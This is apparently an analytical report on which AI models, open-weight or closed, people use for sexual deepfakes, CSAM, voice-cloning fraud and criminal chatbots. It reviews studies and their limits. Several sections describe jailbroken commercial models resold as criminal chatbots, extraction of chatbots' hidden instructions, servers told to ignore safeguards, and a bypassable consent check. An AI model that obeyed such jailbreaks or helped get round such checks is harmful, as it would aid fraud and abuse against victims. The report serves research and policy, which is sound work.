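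Civitai also lets users offer a reward, or "bounty", for content or add-on files. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, found that requests for sexual material grew until they made up most of the bounties. Some users asked for explicit deepfakes, mainly of famous women, despite the site's rules. A bounty is better evidence of demand than an upload because somebody has offered to pay, but it isn't evidence about substitution.

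In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people. The Oxford Internet Institute welcomed the decision in *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025) and expected it to remove all of the roughly 35,000 files that Hawkins and colleagues had studied. Users had already saved many of them, and they put more than 5,000 back online through Hugging Face. On 4chan, nearly all the links to models labelled as sexual led to a single archive. Civitai or Hugging Face had deleted 63% of the archive's files at least once, yet people who knew about the archive could still download them. Counting the surviving files doesn't show how many other people the deletions deterred.

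### Video models

Video has a similar supply chain. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which open-weight video models people use most for sexual content. They chose ten model families, each with more than 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face in October 2025, and counted search results for each name on six Reddit forums, Civitai, and an archive of Civitai's files. The table lists the four families they considered disproportionately used for sexual content. Each cell gives the model's share of the sexual results, followed in brackets by its share of the non-sexual ones.

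| Model | Reddit results | Model files on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 40% (16%) | 62% (41%) | 94% (91%) |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 46% (24%) | 8% (9%) | No data |
| HunyuanVideo | 6% (9%) | 16% (24%) | 5% (3%) |
| LTX-Video | 0.5% (11%) | 6% (3%) | 1% (6%) |

Wan leads on two of the three measures, which is consistent with the 4chan results from a few months later. It made 94% of the sexual videos on Civitai, only slightly more than its 91% share of the other videos there. The evidence against LTX-Video is weak. Only its share of model files was higher for sexual content, and it hardly appeared in the sexual forums on Reddit.

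The shares in each column cover only the ten model families in the sample, all open-weight, so they cannot be used to tell whether people use open models more than closed ones. Kamachee and colleagues avoided searching for NCII itself for ethical and legal reasons. They counted sexual content of every kind, including videos of invented people, and assumed that a model popular for one kind would be popular for NCII too.

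They included one closed model for comparison, Grok Imagine, which Elon Musk's company xAI deliberately allowed to make sexual video. In November 2025 it accounted for 12.7% of the sexual results in their Reddit sample. Its share of the sexual results was 0.58 times its share of the non-sexual ones. The same ratio for Wan was 1.39, although the main table implies a higher figure of about 2.5. Grok therefore had a weaker link to sexual content than Wan, but 12.7% is a large share for a single closed service. The count also came before the mass misuse of Grok's image editor that winter.

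Kamachee and colleagues also compared three generations of Stable Diffusion, all open-weight. Stability AI trained the first on web data that included pornography, and filtered out adult material for the second. The company appears to have dropped the filter for the third, SDXL, though it hasn't published the details.

| Generation | Sexual models on Civitai | Sexual models per non-sexual one |
|---|---|---|
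| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 |

There were about 200 times as many sexual versions of the first generation as of the second. Much of that gap is because few people used the second generation for anything. The ratios imply roughly 75,000 non-sexual versions of the first generation and 930 of the second, an 80-fold difference. The filter may have made the second generation less popular, since Reddit users complained that the model was bad at nudity and celebrities. The second generation also had a different architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering.

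The comparison does show that two open-weight releases from the same company can contribute very differently to misuse. A study that treats "open" and "closed" as uniform categories will not capture this difference. The comparison also illustrates substitution, since people who wanted sexual images could keep using the earlier model instead of the filtered one. The filter therefore limited what the new release added but did not undo the effect of the old one.

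### The models behind nudification services

A pupil can use a website to make a fake nude of a classmate without knowing what a LoRA is. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, by Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, examined 20 popular nudification websites. Some services charge as little as six cents an image. In September 2023, 34 providers of synthetic NCII drew more than 24 million visitors, according to figures from the research company Graphika cited by Kamachee and colleagues. Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph* describes how people who probably earn a commission on referrals advertise these services, in some cases by planting articles full of search terms on government and university websites.

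Nudification sites have little reason to tell customers which model they run. The best general evidence comes from *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 499 publicly reported incidents. Whenever the researchers could identify the nudification tool in an incident, it was built on an open-weight model such as Stable Diffusion. They don't say how many cases that was, and they cite only three reports for the finding. A handful of cases could all involve open-weight models even if a substantial minority of services used something else. The cases also weren't a random sample, because they included only those in which someone had managed to identify the tool.

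The services nobody has identified have a good commercial reason to follow the same pattern. A business that relied on a closed model's API could lose its account at any time, while one with its own copy of an open-weight model can fine-tune it for the one task it sells. Kamachee and colleagues describe a chain in which a developer releases a model, hobbyists modify it and share the results through hosting sites, and app makers add a simple interface. They estimate that there are far fewer developers and hosting sites than apps, so safeguards at the start of the chain could affect many services.

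People also misuse closed models directly. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) lists models from Google, OpenAI and xAI among the technologies that people have used to make NCII. In one investigation it cites, users had got ChatGPT and Gemini to turn photographs of clothed women into pictures of them in bikinis. Such images can be abusive, but many closed services do not produce the explicit nudity that nudification sites sell. Counting both kinds of image as "sexualised images" would make open and closed models look more alike than they are.

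Nudification services are older than the current models. Ding and colleagues note that the 2019 app DeepNude had more than 95,000 active users three years before Stable Diffusion was released. Its pictures were less realistic, and it could not undress images of men because its makers had trained it only on women. Nudification services would therefore still have existed without today's open-weight image models, though they would probably have been worse.

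### Use that nobody sees

These studies all look at places where people publish images, share files or advertise, so they miss pictures that the maker keeps or sends only to the victim. They also miss some of the trade that begins in public. ISD's *High risk small platforms* describes 4chan as a starting point from which images move to more private platforms.

The police face a similar problem. A secretly filmed video may show the offender's tattoo or bedroom, but a synthetic one contains only what the model generated. Wyss, Turk and colleagues explain in *Traces of Abuse* (2026) that most of the useful evidence is on the offender's devices or on the servers of the service that made the image. Investigators usually need a suspect before they can access either. If the offender used a hosted service, its records may include the uploaded photograph, the request, and an IP address.

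The lack of such records probably leads investigators to undercount private use of open-weight models run at home. Open models still may not account for a larger share of private images than of public ones, because people who post on 4chan tend to be comfortable with the technical side of making these images, while a less skilled abuser might use whatever chatbot is already on their phone. Studies of public boards cannot show which effect is larger. Researchers would learn more by interviewing offenders or examining a representative set of seized devices.

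### What abusers would have used instead

The tracing studies offer only indirect evidence about substitution, and the most useful evidence comes from requests on 4chan. Cui and colleagues identified 16,876 requests and matched only 22.6% of them to an image of the same person in the same thread. The true share of requests answered is probably higher, because their face-matching software misses some replies. Still, most requesters apparently did not get what they asked for on the board, and they were asking strangers for images when capable open-weight models were free to download.

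People who request these images are relying on others to make them, which suggests that skill and effort still stop some people from making their own. Some requesters who got no reply may have turned to a nudification service and others may have given up, but no one tracked what they did next.

A much smaller group answers the requests. In the study, 61 named users posted a fifth of the items, and one of them posted 780. At least 17 of the 61 also taught others how to make images. These producers know several models and could switch easily, so withholding one more open model might barely affect them. But if every capable model had been closed from the start, a developer could have shut a user's account long before that user made 780 images.

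Producers may also create demand for deepfakes. Requests on the board peaked when the most prolific producer opened new threads, and the five busiest threads all belonged to active producers. People could have saved up their requests for someone likely to answer. But if a willing producer prompts requests that nobody would otherwise have made, a tool that makes producers faster adds more harm than we would estimate from the time it saves.

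Kamachee and colleagues reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that safeguards on new models are pointless because unsafe ones are already available. Many offenders are teenagers with little technical skill, and small obstacles can deter them even when determined users get around those obstacles. For comparison, the researchers cite research on online piracy, in which removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%.

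The comparison supports their point about obstacles, but it is better evidence about hiding existing files than about withholding a new model. Pirates can also turn to a legal version of the same film, while someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no legal alternative. That person might give up more readily than a pirate or search harder. We can't tell which from the piracy figures, so they don't provide a substitution rate for sexual deepfakes.

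### Is CSAM the one clear case?

Stella Biderman, a researcher at EleutherAI, which builds and publishes open models, reportedly considers CSAM the one clear case in which closed models are safer. Two papers she co-wrote, a 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues and a paper on video models by Kamachee and colleagues, support the idea that it is a clear case, though neither claims it is the only one. The Kapoor paper gave a full mark for evidence of marginal risk only to the CSAM study.

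Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, says that open-weight models are offenders' "tool of choice" for this crime because they run offline, where there is little opportunity for moderation. Closed services are riskier for offenders because US law requires online providers to report any child sexual abuse material they discover. The first Stable Diffusion models were also trained on a dataset that contained real abuse images, but the developer of a closed model could make the same mistake.

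A closed model is safer only if its developer moderates its use. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) warns that models for the general public can also produce such images. Campaigners estimated that Grok produced some 23,000 sexualised images of children in 11 days. The fair comparison is therefore between an open-weight release and a closed service with working filters, and the closed service has a clear advantage.

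The word "one" is harder to defend, because almost everything that makes open models useful for producing CSAM also makes them useful for producing NCII of adults: offline use, removable filters, and LoRAs of a particular person. Kapoor and colleagues themselves found considerable marginal risk for adult NCII. The tracing evidence since then is at least as extensive for adults, because researchers can legally collect and study far more of the material.

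The adult case is less certain for two reasons. Adult nudity is legal in many countries, so some closed services allow it, and their users need an open model less. A filter can block every sexual image of a child, but a service that allows adult nudity must determine whether the person in the photograph consented. Closed models would therefore probably prevent a smaller share of adult NCII than of CSAM, but adult NCII could still account for more of the total harm from open releases if there is much more of it.

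## Tracing cloned voices used in fraud

There is much less evidence about which tools fraudsters use to clone voices than about which tools people use to make sexual deepfakes. Researchers can copy deepfakes from public websites by the thousand, but few victims of a fraudulent phone call have a recording of it. Most of the evidence on voice cloning comes from one well-documented case, tests of companies that sell the service, and laboratory research on synthetic speech.

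### How voice cloning works

A cloning model first learns from recordings of many speakers how human voices differ in pitch, tone and rhythm. It can then identify what is distinctive about a new voice from only a short sample. Given some text, it predicts how that person would sound reading it, and a component called a vocoder turns the prediction into audio. The commercial service Speechify accepts samples of 5 to 60 seconds, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026).

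This method, text-to-speech, works well for a recorded message. It is more awkward in conversation, because someone has to type each reply while the victim waits. The software used to add another four to seven seconds, but Pindrop, which sells software that detects voice fraud, reports in its *Voice Intelligence and Security Report* (2025) that this delay has almost disappeared. Voice conversion avoids the typing because the fraudster speaks into a microphone and the software changes the voice but keeps the words.

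Alobera, López and Lasa, of the security company NCC Group, built a live voice-cloning system, described in *Realtime AI-Supported Voice Conversion (Deepfake) and its applications on Vishing*. They fine-tuned an existing model on a few minutes of public recordings of their target. Training took a few hours on a laptop whose graphics processor had only four gigabytes of memory. NCC's staff then used cloned voices to phone employees of client organisations, and obtained confidential information, password resets and changes of email address. They also faked the caller's number and had a specialist in telephone deception make the calls. Alobera and colleagues don't report how many calls failed, or how the specialist would have done without the clone, so their work shows that the method is feasible but not how much the cloning contributed.

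They also don't name the model they started from. Because they could fine-tune it and run it on their own machine, no provider could have stopped them. Criminals may not have needed this ability much so far. The security company Group-IB, quoted in CCStartup's *Here's how deepfake vishing attacks work* (2025), said that both open-source projects and commercial APIs had demonstrated live impersonation, but that its use in real attacks remained limited.

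### Checks at commercial services

A company that clones voices on its own servers can keep logs, ask for proof of the speaker's consent, record payment details and add a watermark (a hidden signal that identifies the audio as its own). Someone running a downloaded model can skip all of these measures. The protection a closed service offers in practice depends on which of them the company uses.

In March 2025 the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports published tests of six voice-cloning services. On four of them, its staff easily cloned a colleague's voice from publicly available audio. The table uses the results Brookman (2025) gave to a Senate committee in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*.

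| Service | Consent check | Name or email enough to open an account |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Tick a box | No |
| Speechify | Tick a box | Yes |
| PlayHT | Tick a box | Yes |
| Lovo | Tick a box | Yes |
| Descript | Speak a set phrase | Yes |
| Resemble AI | Speak a set phrase | No |

Of the six companies Consumer Reports assessed, only Resemble AI both checked consent and asked for more than a name or email address. Biometric Update noted in *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* that ElevenLabs was one of the few services that charged for a clone. A payment gives investigators a record to follow after a fraud, though it doesn't prevent one. Consumer Reports chose the companies to represent a range of practices, so the results don't show what proportion of the market lacks checks.

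A service may also have a check that is easy to bypass. By July 2026 Speechify was asking users to read a script aloud before it cloned a voice, but the law students who prepared the Consumer Federation of America's complaint found that users could say anything or upload an existing recording instead. The students then had Speechify's voices read several known scams, including a grandchild begging for $5,000 in bail money. The complaint argues that accounts opened with only an email address leave no trail to a real person. That seems too strong, because Speechify's listed plans reserve cloning for paying customers, though the students also describe ways around some of its paywalls.

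Closed services of this kind offer little protection before a fraud takes place, but they may help afterwards, since the company can ban a customer or give records to the police. A ban does more against a fraudster who converts their voice live, and so needs the service for every call, than against one who can keep playing a downloaded recording.

Outsiders can't tell how often companies use these powers. Senator Margaret Hassan sent voice-cloning companies letters, published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). She asked ElevenLabs how many users it had banned for scams, and how many forbidden clones it had caught before and after the software generated them. Answers from several companies would give the first rough idea of how much misuse closed services block, but they would leave out any misuse the companies missed.

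### The Biden robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call that used an imitation of Joe Biden's voice to urge them not to vote. The purpose was political rather than financial, but few voice-cloning cases have such a full public record.

Four days later Pindrop's chief executive named the probable tool in *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall* (Balasubramaniyan, 2024). The company took a 39-second recording, removed silence and noise, reduced the sound to telephone quality and cut it into 155 quarter-second segments. Software then summarised the traces of machine generation as a string of numbers and compared it with those of 122 text-to-speech systems. Pindrop put the likelihood that the caller had used "ElevenLabs or a TTS system using similar components" at 99%. ElevenLabs' own detection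 tool gave an 84% likelihood that the recording was made with ElevenLabs software.

The 99% figure is the software's confidence in one result, not a measured error rate. Balasubramaniyan reports no test of the procedure on phone recordings of known origin. The words "similar components" also matter for comparing open and closed models. Google Cloud points out that training a clone relies on open-source libraries and algorithms, so an open-weight model and a commercial service could share parts that leave similar traces.

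ElevenLabs had customer accounts, so it could trace a cloned voice further than any analysis of the sound could. Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024) reports that, according to an unnamed person familiar with the matter, the deepfake had been traced to its creator, whose account ElevenLabs then suspended. Neowin's *Deepfake pre-election robocalls of Joe Biden tracked to a Texas firm* reports that when New Hampshire's attorney general linked the calls to a Texas company, his office still could not confirm that ElevenLabs' tool was involved.

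Paul Carpenter, the New Orleans magician who made the recording, confirmed that he had used ElevenLabs and showed NBC News how he had produced it in less than 20 minutes for $1, according to the Washington Examiner's *New Orleans magician claims rival Democratic campaign asked him to make fake Biden robocalls*. He also had a clearer and more complete version than the one voters had heard. His account, Pindrop's analysis and the reported suspension together make the identification of ElevenLabs about as secure as one can expect without the company's records.

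The US telecommunications regulator, the FCC, later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) cites Pindrop's analysis and NBC's interview as evidence of ElevenLabs' role and does not mention account records. The FCC established Kramer's role largely through telephone companies. Investigators traced the calls back through three firms to Kramer as the client, citing a reply that one firm sent about two weeks before Carpenter's interview. They could have traced the calls the same way if Carpenter had used an open-weight model at home.

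Suspending the account also came too late, because the callers had already used the recording for 9,581 calls. A refusal at the start might have stopped Carpenter, or he might have tried another company. In 2026 the students testing Speechify cloned Biden's voice from a speech and had it read the same message. If one closed service refuses a customer like Carpenter, he may turn to another closed service with weaker checks. Keeping a voice model closed would then prevent less harm than we would expect from its developer's safeguards.

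### Frauds with no known generator

Reports of voice fraud usually describe the deception and the loss but don't name the software. The Joint Economic Committee's letters mention a British energy company whose manager sent more than $240,000 abroad in 2019 after hearing what he took for his boss's voice, and a bank manager in Hong Kong who authorised $35 million in transfers in 2020. They also mention a man who went to prison in 2025 for his part in taking about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families. The letters don't identify the tool used in any of these cases. The two corporate frauds at least suggest that criminals could clone voices well enough before today's models appeared, which matters when setting a baseline for the harm those models add.

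In the New Hampshire case, the claim that the callers had used AI came from the victims. People who have been deceived by a voice are poor judges of whether it was synthetic. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 participants each listened to 16 scam recordings and tried to tell synthetic voices from human ones. They were right 37.5% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from guessing, and they mistook human voices for synthetic ones as well as the reverse. Some victims who report a clone may therefore have heard an actor on a bad line, while others may have heard a clone without suspecting it. The study was small, but its result is a good reason to count victims' impressions separately from confirmed cases.

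### How software identifies a generator

Attribution software for speech, like the software for images, looks for traces that a generator leaves in its output. The simplest kind is a closed-set classifier. Researchers train it on labelled speech from a fixed list of generators, and it assigns every new recording to one of them, even if the recording came from none of them. Researchers have to retrain it as new generators appear.

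A classifier that identifies which model cloned a voice can badly distort the comparison between open and closed models if its training data omits some open ones. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cloned calls, closed services produced 400, open models in the training data produced 300, and open models missing from it produced 300. If the classifier labels all calls from familiar generators correctly and splits the rest evenly between open and closed, it will report 550 closed calls and 450 open ones, although open models produced 600.

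Detectors' training data probably omits many voice generators. In 2024, Pindrop trained its detector on more than 500 speech engines, up from 120 the year before, but Hugging Face alone hosted over 2,400 text-to-speech models. Many of those must be variants of one another, and a classifier trained on one model may recognise its variants. Even so, anyone can fine-tune an open model and keep the result private, so no training list will be complete.

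Open-set methods can label a recording "unknown" when it doesn't closely resemble the output of any generator they know. *Anchoring the Unknown* (2026) reports that researchers have usually tested these methods on only a few generators held out of training, so their measured accuracy is a weak guide to performance on real fraud. Another approach, source verification, compares two recordings and estimates whether the same generator made both. *Forensic Similarity for Speech Deepfakes* (2025) explains that investigators can add new reference recordings without retraining the whole system. The police could, for example, compare a fraudulent call with speech from a model on a suspect's computer.

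Most classifiers don't show how they reached a result, which makes errors hard to spot. *Synthetic Speech Attribution via Prototypical Networks* (2026) tests a method that matches parts of a recording's spectrogram (a chart of its sound frequencies over time) to typical examples from each generator. An expert can then examine the parts that matched, which would be useful in court, where a defendant may dispute the result.

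Phone lines make all of these methods harder to use. A traditional line samples sound 8,000 times a second, which removes all frequencies above 4,000 hertz. Pindrop found particularly strong signs of synthesis in the robocall's fricatives, the hissing sounds in words such as "preference", but much of the energy in sounds like "s" lies above that limit. Mobile networks then compress the call, which discards detail that listeners would hardly notice and adds distortions. If a victim plays a voicemail aloud and records it on a second phone, the loudspeaker and the room distort it further. A classifier trained on clean audio may mistake any of these changes for signs of a particular generator. Training it on degraded recordings should help, but mainly with the kinds of degradation in its training data.

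To judge how well a method traces cloned voices in fraud calls, researchers need its error rate on calls from real networks, including some made with unfamiliar generators. They can't simply use its error rate on clean laboratory recordings.

### A dataset that could give the shares

No published dataset appears to show how much voice fraud uses open-weight models and how much uses closed ones. Li and colleagues' review of 499 incidents, which was useful for studying nudification tools, categorized each case by the type of output, the people harmed, the kind of harm and what went wrong, but not by the model used.

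Pindrop has the most relevant data. Its software analysed 130 million calls to businesses' contact centres, and it found synthetic voices in 0.33% of calls in the last quarter of 2024. The company says it can identify the specific model behind a voice, but it doesn't break down the published figure by model. The figure also doesn't measure fraud. Pindrop counted one fraud attempt in every 599 calls that year, or 0.17%. If the two figures covered the same calls, nearly half of the synthetic voices would have belonged to callers who weren't attempting fraud, even if every fraudster had used one.

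A better study would start with a random sample of confirmed fraud calls, whether or not anyone suspected AI. The researchers would need the original audio from the bank or phone company, and would use a classifier to label each voice as human or as the output of an open model, a closed service or an unknown generator. They would also need to test the classifier on speech of known origin sent over the same phone lines to measure its errors. Banks could supply such a sample more easily than families, who rarely record their calls, so the result might not apply to scams that imitate a grandchild.

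The unknown class would probably cause more uncertainty than sampling error. In the earlier example, a perfect open-set classifier would label 40% of calls closed, 30% open and 30% unknown, so the true open share could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. With 1,000 calls, sampling error would add only about three percentage points either way. Closed services could narrow the range by searching their logs for the unidentified recordings. If every major provider searched and found nothing, an open model would become the more likely source.

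## Which models criminal chatbots and scam operations use

Researchers have more evidence about written scams than about fraudulent phone calls, which are rarely recorded. They can buy and analyze the chatbots that some criminals sell, and people who have worked in scam operations can describe the tools they used. Closed models have appeared more often than open-weight ones in both kinds of evidence. It is harder to tell how closely this reflects what scammers actually use, because someone running a model at home is much less likely to be noticed.

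### Chatbots on sale in 2023

The first systematic study is now mainly of historical interest. Lin, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Malla*, collected 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums between November 2022 and October 2023. Among them they found 14 services that promised to write malicious code, phishing emails or fake websites. ("Malla" is their abbreviation for a malicious application built on a language model.)

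They obtained nine of the 14, two as free samples and seven by paying. Two of the nine were only jailbreak prompts, which are text that gets an existing model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. The researchers then identified the model behind each of the other seven.

| Service | Underlying model | Type | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil-GPT | OpenAI Davinci-003 | Closed | Source code |
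| WolfGPT | OpenAI Davinci-002 | Closed | Source code |
| BadGPT | OpenAI GPT-3.5 | Closed | Network traffic |
| XXXGPT | OpenAI GPT-3.5 | Closed | Its page on the chatbot site Poe |
| EscapeGPT | OpenAI GPT-3.5 | Closed | Network traffic and text classifier |
| DarkGPT | OpenAI Davinci-003 | Closed | Its own claim and text classifier |
| FreedomGPT | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | Open-weight | Download link in its code and text classifier |

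Lin and colleagues used a classifier to identify the models behind the last three because the sellers ran the servers and could have put any model's name on them. To train it, they gave 20 malicious requests to six candidate models, repeated them at 21 randomness settings, and collected 15,114 answers. The classifier distinguished the models by their prose and code. About 87% of the answers it assigned to a model came from that model (precision), and it correctly identified about 87% of each model's answers (recall).

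The classifier agreed with the earlier clue for all three services. This agreement is more reassuring than the 87% figure, because this was another closed-set classifier and could choose only among its six candidates.

Six of the seven services ran on closed models, all from OpenAI. The researchers never got access to another five, so the split across all twelve could be anywhere from six closed and six open-weight to eleven closed and one open-weight.

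OpenAI's models were popular partly because they were still weakly guarded at the time, despite being closed. Lin and colleagues class the two Davinci models as uncensored, and the sellers of Evil-GPT and WolfGPT passed customers' requests to them without adding a jailbreak prompt. GPT-3.5 refused some requests, but many jailbreaks for it were circulating. Using an API also meant that sellers didn't have to train or run a model themselves.

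Quality mattered too, though more for code than for email. DarkGPT, which used a closed model, produced malicious code that compiled in 65% of attempts, compared with 21% for FreedomGPT. The two scored the same on phishing emails, with 87% of attempts readable and 13% both readable and able to get past a spam filter. So an open-weight model could already match at least one closed model in 2023 at the task closest to ordinary scams.

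OpenAI retired both Davinci models in January 2024, and three of the services stopped working. FreedomGPT was still running in March, and XXXGPT, whose seller used GPT-3.5, was too.

Lin and colleagues also examined 198 malicious chatbots that people had built on Poe and a similar site, FlowGPT. All but two used closed models. This is poor evidence of what criminals prefer, because the builders had to choose from the models the sites offered.

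The researchers identified the models the sellers used, but could not connect the services to actual fraud. They compared the services' output with 71 phishing emails and 36,343 phishing pages that others had collected since late 2022, and found no close match. This was a weak test, since a chatbot can word the same email in many ways.

### Was WormGPT what its sellers claimed?

WormGPT, the best known of these services, was one of the five that Lin and colleagues could not examine. Its developer said in 2023 that he had fine-tuned GPT-J, a small open-weight model from EleutherAI, on malware and other criminal material. If this is true, WormGPT would be a clear example of someone turning published weights into a criminal product.

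The evidence for this comes mostly from the developer's own claims. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, repeats the account of the training data only as an allegation. Security researchers who tried WormGPT got persuasive business emails, but a jailbroken GPT-3.5 could also have written them. Lin and colleagues paid for access and never received it, and several forum users complained of the same thing.

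Lin and colleagues found two cryptocurrency addresses for WormGPT that took in $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023, in 84 payments averaging about $337. The developer told the news site Krebs on Security (2023) that roughly 200 customers had paid, more than twice the number of payments found. The other customers may have paid earlier or by another route, or he may have exaggerated.

*WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025) reports that Krebs published the developer's name on 8 August and that the project closed the same day. Payments were therefore still arriving five weeks after the closure, and some of those customers may have received nothing. The revenue shows that people would pay for a chatbot that never refused, but not that they received one or that it ran on GPT-J.

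FraudGPT, a rival, may not have existed. Researchers at Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, negotiated at length with its seller and received a username and password that didn't work. The seller then asked for cryptocurrency in return for a program to break into FraudGPT's own login page. Talos concluded that he had no working product and was defrauding his customers, several of whom confirmed it. A count of criminal chatbots based on advertisements will include some that contain no model.

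### Later services under the same name

"WormGPT" has since become a brand that anyone can use. Simonovich, of the security company Cato Networks, gained access to two chatbots that unrelated sellers had advertised under the name in October 2024 and February 2025. He concluded that the older one ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, and the newer one on xAI's Grok, through its API.

Customers used both chatbots through Telegram. Simonovich identified the underlying models by getting the chatbots to reveal their hidden instructions. When he questioned the newer chatbot further, its replies also named Grok. The older chatbot's instructions included a rule against answering like "the standard Mixtral model", and its replies contained technical details that match Mixtral's design.

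A chatbot's output is weaker evidence of its underlying model than source code, because chatbots can be wrong about which model they are and a seller can write a false name into the instructions. The technical details make Mixtral more likely, but they are public, so another model could have learned them from the web.

If Simonovich is right, the two sellers faced different risks of being cut off. He told The Record, in *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*, that xAI could search its traffic for the Grok seller's instructions and cancel his access, although the seller might return with new instructions. Mistral cannot do this to someone running his own copy of Mixtral.

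CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* reports that sellers usually build such tools from open-source models, but it gives no count. Lin and colleagues found the opposite. The market may well have shifted as open-weight models improved and OpenAI withdrew its least guarded models. But the apparent shift could partly reflect false advertising, since sellers who only put a jailbreak prompt in front of a commercial model have a strong incentive to claim they built their own.

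The models behind more recent products are no easier to identify. The makers of WormGPT 4, on sale since about September 2025 for $50 a month, will neither confirm nor deny that they trained a model, according to Unit 42. Two details suggest that the free KawaiiGPT relies on other companies' models, although it supposedly runs on its own. Unit 42's staff often had it working in under five minutes, which would be quick for a program that included a large model, and one of its creator's updates mentions work involving "Grok / Claude". The security company SOCRadar suspects that two public websites using the WormGPT name either run jailbroken versions of existing models or are simply frauds.

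### Downloaded models and exposed servers

A scammer can skip these sellers and download a model. Talos points to Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own computer, which offers a version of Meta's Llama 2 that doesn't refuse requests. Talos believes that many criminals jailbreak mainstream models instead, because running their own requires powerful hardware and the sellers are dishonest. This is plausible, and Talos follows these forums closely, but it gives no figures.

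Someone without a powerful computer might run a model on a stranger's. Ollama, a program for running open-weight models, normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. *Silent Brothers*, published by SentinelLABS in January 2026, reports that researchers at the security company SentinelOne and the internet-scanning company Censys found 175,108 such machines in 130 countries over 293 days. The machines most often ran Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 models. An outsider could use one to write spam for free while its owner paid for the electricity.

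The scan counted machines that criminals could use, but did not measure whether any did. At least 201 of the machines, or about one in 870, had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards, though the researchers could see only some of the instructions. The owners of those machines may have wanted nothing worse than explicit fiction. More than a third of all the machines appeared just once, which would make them unreliable for a scammer who needs a chatbot all day.

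SentinelLABS describes how criminals could exploit open models for scams and other crimes, but it did not observe any scams in its scan. OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026), a partly AI-generated entry in an incident database, overstates these findings by reporting that hackers are already exploiting thousands of open models for these purposes.

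Attackers do look for these machines. The security company GreyNoise set up decoy Ollama servers and recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. But in one of the two campaigns it found, the attackers were trying to make the servers connect to computers they controlled, which is unrelated to writing scam messages.

### What criminals discuss

Forums provide a broader view because people there compare tools as well as advertise them. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched an archive of cybercrime forums and chat channels for discussions of AI. They found 97,895 threads from November 2022 to December 2025 and read more than 3,000 of them closely.

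People on the forums had mostly adopted mainstream products. Many asked for free access to chatbots made for crime, but there was very little discussion of whether these chatbots were useful. People also steadily traded credit for OpenAI's services, which suggests that free open-weight models didn't suit everyone. AI had made the most difference to some romance scams and to work that criminals had already largely automated, such as running fake social media accounts and manipulating search results.

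Hughes and colleagues counted how many threads mentioned Claude, Codex, Gemini, Grok, ChatGPT and Perplexity, and ChatGPT came first by a wide margin. They did not count threads that mentioned Llama, Qwen or Mistral, so the counts can't be used to compare open and closed models. Their conclusion about mainstream products is more reliable than the chart of these counts because it comes mainly from reading the threads.

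Fraudsters in particular may not talk about AI much. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) analysed nine fraud and hacking communities on Dread, a dark-web forum, from 2018 to January 2026. AI terms appeared in 0.40% of posts and 0.27% of comments, and names like WormGPT came up 109 times in about 373,000 posts and comments. The percentages understate recent interest, since more than half of the period was before ChatGPT's release. Most of the discussion of AI was in communities about techniques and stolen data, and little was in those about forged documents, banks or money laundering.

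### Inside the scam compounds

The most direct evidence comes from people who have worked in scam operations. In a romance-baiting scam, a scammer poses as a friend or lover for weeks, then steers the victim towards a fake investment. Criminal syndicates run many of these scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, often with trafficked workers. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025, most of them low-level scammers who had survived trafficking.

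From late 2024 the interviews also covered AI. All 34 people interviewed in this period said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They pasted in a victim's messages to get a suggested reply, translated their own messages, or asked for a draft in the style of, for example, a wealthy professional. Thirty said they were told to connect through a VPN, which hides a user's location. Managers also told workers to avoid Chinese models, for fear that the Chinese government was watching.

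That fear makes sense for a Chinese company's app, but not for a Chinese open-weight model running on the compound's own computers, which would send nothing to China or to OpenAI. The syndicates employ software teams and AI specialists who could presumably have set one up, but workers copied and pasted text into the American company's ChatGPT website instead. Perhaps nobody in charge had considered running a model locally, but it is at least as likely that they used ChatGPT because it was good, easy to use and unlikely to get them caught.

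They had reason to feel safe, because when Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used filters, including OpenAI's own, the filters flagged none of them. A request to make a message sound warmer looks the same whether it comes from a scammer or from someone sincere. Removing a model's refusals does little for a scammer whose requests it already accepts. Sexual deepfakes are different because the request itself reveals the purpose.

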